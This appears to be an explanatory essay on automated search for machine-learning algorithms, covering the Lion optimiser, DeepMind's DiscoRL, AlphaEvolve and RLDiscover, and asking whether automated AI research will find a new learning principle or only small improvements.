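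$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\big[\operatorname{sign}(0.9\,m + 0.1\,g) + \lambda w\big], \qquad m \leftarrow 0.99\,m + 0.01\,g$$

Here w is a parameter, g is its current gradient, m is a running average of past gradients, η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. Lion uses only the sign of the weighted sum of m and g, so apart from weight decay, every parameter moves by the same amount. If m is 0.2 and g is −1, the sum is 0.08, so the parameter moves down by η even though the latest gradient alone would move it up. Lion also needs less memory than AdamW because it stores one running average for each parameter instead of two.

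Lion cut the compute for training some image models by up to a factor of five. In language models with 1.1 to 7.5 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, it didn't improve text prediction and raised average test scores only slightly. signSGD, a hand-designed optimiser published in 2018, had already used only the sign.

The search required a lot of computation. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) notes that a single run evaluated about 30,000 functions, even though it started from known optimisers. To reduce the computation needed, Chen and colleagues used tests that took at most 20 minutes on one chip, although the target tasks could be more than 10,000 times larger. Programs often kept improving on the small tests after they had started getting worse on a task 500 times larger.

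A later search, described in *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025), also found updates based on the sign. The paper presents this as independent evidence that such updates work well. But the search's training runs lasted only 500 steps, so the agreement may partly reflect what works in short tests.

### DiscoRL

In the strongest result so far, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind used a search to discover a rule for reinforcement learning. They published the method, DiscoRL, in *Nature*.

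In ordinary reinforcement learning, people decide what an agent should predict, such as its future reward, and how its experience should change those predictions. In DiscoRL, a second neural network, called the meta-network, determines much of this instead. Besides choosing actions and estimating their value, the agent produces two lists of numbers with no assigned meaning. The meta-network takes a short stretch of the agent's experience, including its outputs and rewards, and calculates targets for those outputs. The agent then adjusts its parameters to bring its outputs closer to the targets.

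The meta-network starts out random, so at first its targets are useless. The researchers use it to train a large population of agents, each in its own environment. They measure how well the agents perform after several updates and calculate how a small change to the meta-network would have affected that performance. They then change the meta-network in the direction that would have improved performance. After the search, they freeze the meta-network and use it to train new agents from scratch.

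The search found the first rule, Disco57, using 57 Atari games. Disco57 scored 13.86 on those games, more than any earlier published rule, according to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a reader's summary of the paper. The score is an average that leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1.

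Results on other games matter more, because the search had optimised the rule for Atari. Disco57 beat the published methods on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and reached third place on the leaderboard of a 2021 contest for the dungeon game NetHack. The researchers then added ProcGen and 30 three-dimensional tasks to the search. The new rule, Disco103, did about as well as Disco57 on Atari and better on every other reported benchmark. On games that were not part of the search, it matched human performance in Crafter, a survival game, and came close to DeepMind's planning system MuZero in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes.

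Some of what the search found was new. The outputs without assigned meanings often rose sharply before large rewards and contained information about how varied the agent's later actions would be. The rule also used bootstrapping, a method engineers have used for decades, in which later predictions set the targets for earlier ones.

People still designed the agent's network, the general form of the updates and the method for improving the meta-network, so DiscoRL replaced only part of a learning algorithm. The rule it found is a neural network rather than a short formula. If the rule contains a compact principle, researchers still have to extract it, and they don't yet have a clear account of what the rule's predictions represent.

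### Outside tests of the discovered rule

*GREMLIN* (2026), by the independent researcher Gaspard, compared Disco103 with DQN, a human-designed method that DeepMind published in 2015. DQN did better on four of the six tasks and Disco103 on the other two. Four of the tasks were Atari games that had been used in the search for Disco103, and DQN did better on two of those. But Gaspard used small networks that received the contents of the console's memory instead of images, and trained them for four million steps, compared with 200 million in the *Nature* experiments. The results therefore don't contradict DeepMind's, but they suggest that Disco103's advantage depends on the conditions.

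Gaspard also ran a new search using games generated by random neural networks, which could supply unlimited practice. The resulting rule did better than an untrained one on all 26 test games but worse than DQN on most of them. The search used about 616 hours of graphics-chip time, whereas finding Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 cores of Google's own chips, so a larger search might do better.

Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, used Disco103 in cooperative tasks, where an agent's partner is learning too. In a navigation task, MAPPO, a human-designed method, did better after short training, but Disco103 did slightly better after eight times as much training. In one kitchen from the cooking game Overcooked, agents trained with MAPPO scored 18.5 with their usual partners but only 3.0 with unfamiliar ones, while agents trained with Disco103 scored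 about 10 with unfamiliar partners. A rule discovered in single-player games can evidently be useful in different settings, though it isn't always better than existing rules.

### Search by language models

Language models can change a program more purposefully than random mutation can. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, uses them to propose changes to code and scores the results with automatic tests. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method. It also sped up one part of the training code for Google's Gemini models by 23%, which reduced their total training time by 1%. Neither result changed how the models learn. *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs*, a summary of later DeepMind work, reports that AlphaEvolve also found learning algorithms that beat leading methods for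 games with hidden information. The one algorithm it names is a new variant of an established technique.

Other systems design new networks. In 2025, Yixiu Liu and colleagues reported that their system ASI-Arch ran 1,773 experiments and found 106 leading designs. All of them used linear attention, an existing family of methods that need less computation than the Transformer's usual attention mechanism.

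The measured gains also depend heavily on the starting point. In *RLDiscover*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) had language models rewrite five parts of standard reinforcement-learning programs. Performance improved in all 26 combinations of task and program. For one program, SAC, the median gain over 17 tasks was 39.8% when the search started from the team's own version. On nine of these tasks, the team also started the search from stronger open-source versions. The median gain on those nine was 2.6%, compared with about 20% from the team's own version. The table shows average scores on four of these nine tasks, all of which involve simulated movement.

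| Task | Own version | After search | Open-source version | After search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,094 | 9,054 | 11,002 | 11,065 |
| Cheetah run | 302 | 647 | 713 | 856 |
| Walker2d | 3,883 | 5,429 | 4,672 | 4,690 |
| Ant | 3,733 | 3,786 | 4,075 | 5,189 |

On four of the nine tasks, including three in the table, the improved version of the weaker program still scored below the unmodified open-source one, so much of the apparent progress there only made up for a weak start. Luck also affects the scores. The same program scored 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9 in three runs of a robot-arm task. The searches repeatedly found one useful change, an error measure less sensitive to extreme values. It appeared in 16 of the 17 best SAC programs, but statisticians have used such measures since the 1960s.

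*Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a stricter test. AI agents develop an algorithm on some data sets, and the researchers then score it on others that the agents never saw. The researchers tested three open-weight language models, and none consistently beat the standard algorithms. On the unseen data, the best model's Elo rating was 146 points below that of the standard algorithms, which means they should win about 70% of direct comparisons. Their lead over this model was larger on the unseen data than on the data it had worked with, a sign that its algorithms had become too specialised to the latter. These models date from 2025, however, and stronger ones might do better.

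### Why the gains have been modest

A search can find only algorithms that its candidate programs can express. AutoML-Zero's programs had no loops and handled one example at a time, so they couldn't represent some techniques that modern networks depend on. Widening the search helps only if it can still find good candidates among far more bad ones. Starting from a working algorithm makes this easier but makes a radical discovery less likely. When Goldie and colleagues gave their agents standard code instead of empty files, the success rate rose from 75% to 92%, but the new algorithms often stayed close to the originals.

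Small tests can also hide the benefit of a better scaling exponent. Chen and colleagues tried a program on larger tasks only if it had beaten the existing method on smaller ones. Li and colleagues also began with short training runs and dropped most programs that did badly. This saves a lot of computing, but it could eliminate a method with a better exponent. Researchers could avoid this by training each candidate at several sizes and scoring how quickly its error falls, but they could then test far fewer candidates with the same amount of computing.

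It's also possible that there is no large improvement to find. The searches so far are only weak evidence for this, because they could easily have missed one. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a much better learning rule exists, and that the searches had a 10% chance of finding it if so. Their failure should lower the estimate only to about 47%. If the chance of finding it was 80%, the estimate should fall to about 17%. The searches covered narrow spaces and used small tests, so the first case seems closer to the truth. DiscoRL is also some evidence that people have left improvements unfound, because it improved on rules that experts had been refining for decades.

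### AI systems as researchers

Today's AI agents can do much more of the research process than these searches do, but most of their success has been in engineering. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to speed up the code that trains a small language model. Anthropic's models made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025 and about 52 times faster in April 2026. This is rapid progress at optimising a known method, but it isn't evidence that the models can invent a new one.

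Kirgis and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to show how often agents fail, but they suggest that agents' research judgement lags behind their engineering skill.

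AI has done better in mathematics. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) mentions a batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts produced by OpenAI's systems, many with proofs that a computer can check. Checking such a proof is easy. Testing a new learning rule is harder because someone has to train models with it, perhaps very large ones. AI might therefore advance the theory of learning before it finds a better learning rule.

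Automated research could also speed up AI without a new principle. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) considers what happens once AIs can do all AI research. If every doubling of research effort made AI software four times as efficient, the same chips could run four times as many AI researchers. Their work would bring even larger gains, and progress would keep accelerating. If every doubling made software less than twice as efficient, progress would slow down as the easy improvements ran out.

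Eth and Davidson find that software efficiency has probably grown faster than research effort, which would favour acceleration. They note that a fixed supply of chips would limit experiments and that training each new system could take months. Their argument requires only ordinary improvements, not sudden jumps. Cunningham and colleagues (September 2026) judge that the feedback loops aren't yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

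### A hidden principle or many small improvements

Automated researchers might find a general principle of learning sooner than people would. Thousands of copies could pursue strange ideas that no scientist would risk a career on, and could test each one in many fields. If they do find such a principle, separate searches with different starting points should arrive at the same unfamiliar mechanism. That mechanism should beat the best existing methods, not just weak versions of them, and keep its advantage on new kinds of task and in larger models.

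Automated researchers might instead use up the small improvements first, because most searches favour whatever raises a score soonest. We would then see many gains of a few per cent that overlap and shrink when researchers compare them with stronger methods. The number of useful discoveries per experiment would also fall, even as the number of experiments grew.

The evidence so far fits the second expectation better. The gains in RLDiscover mostly shrank when the search started from better programs, and Lion's advantage nearly disappeared on large language models. DiscoRL is the best evidence for the first expectation because its rule uses unfamiliar predictions, works on games outside the search, and improved when the search included more environments. But it didn't consistently beat DQN in Gaspard's small test, and no independent search has yet found the same mechanism.

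Automated research could produce small improvements first and discover a new principle later. While small improvements are plentiful, a company has little reason to use its computing power on ideas that will probably fail. As those improvements run out, unusual ideas become more worth trying. A slowdown in automated research might therefore come before the discovery of a new principle, and wouldn't by itself show that there was nothing left to find.
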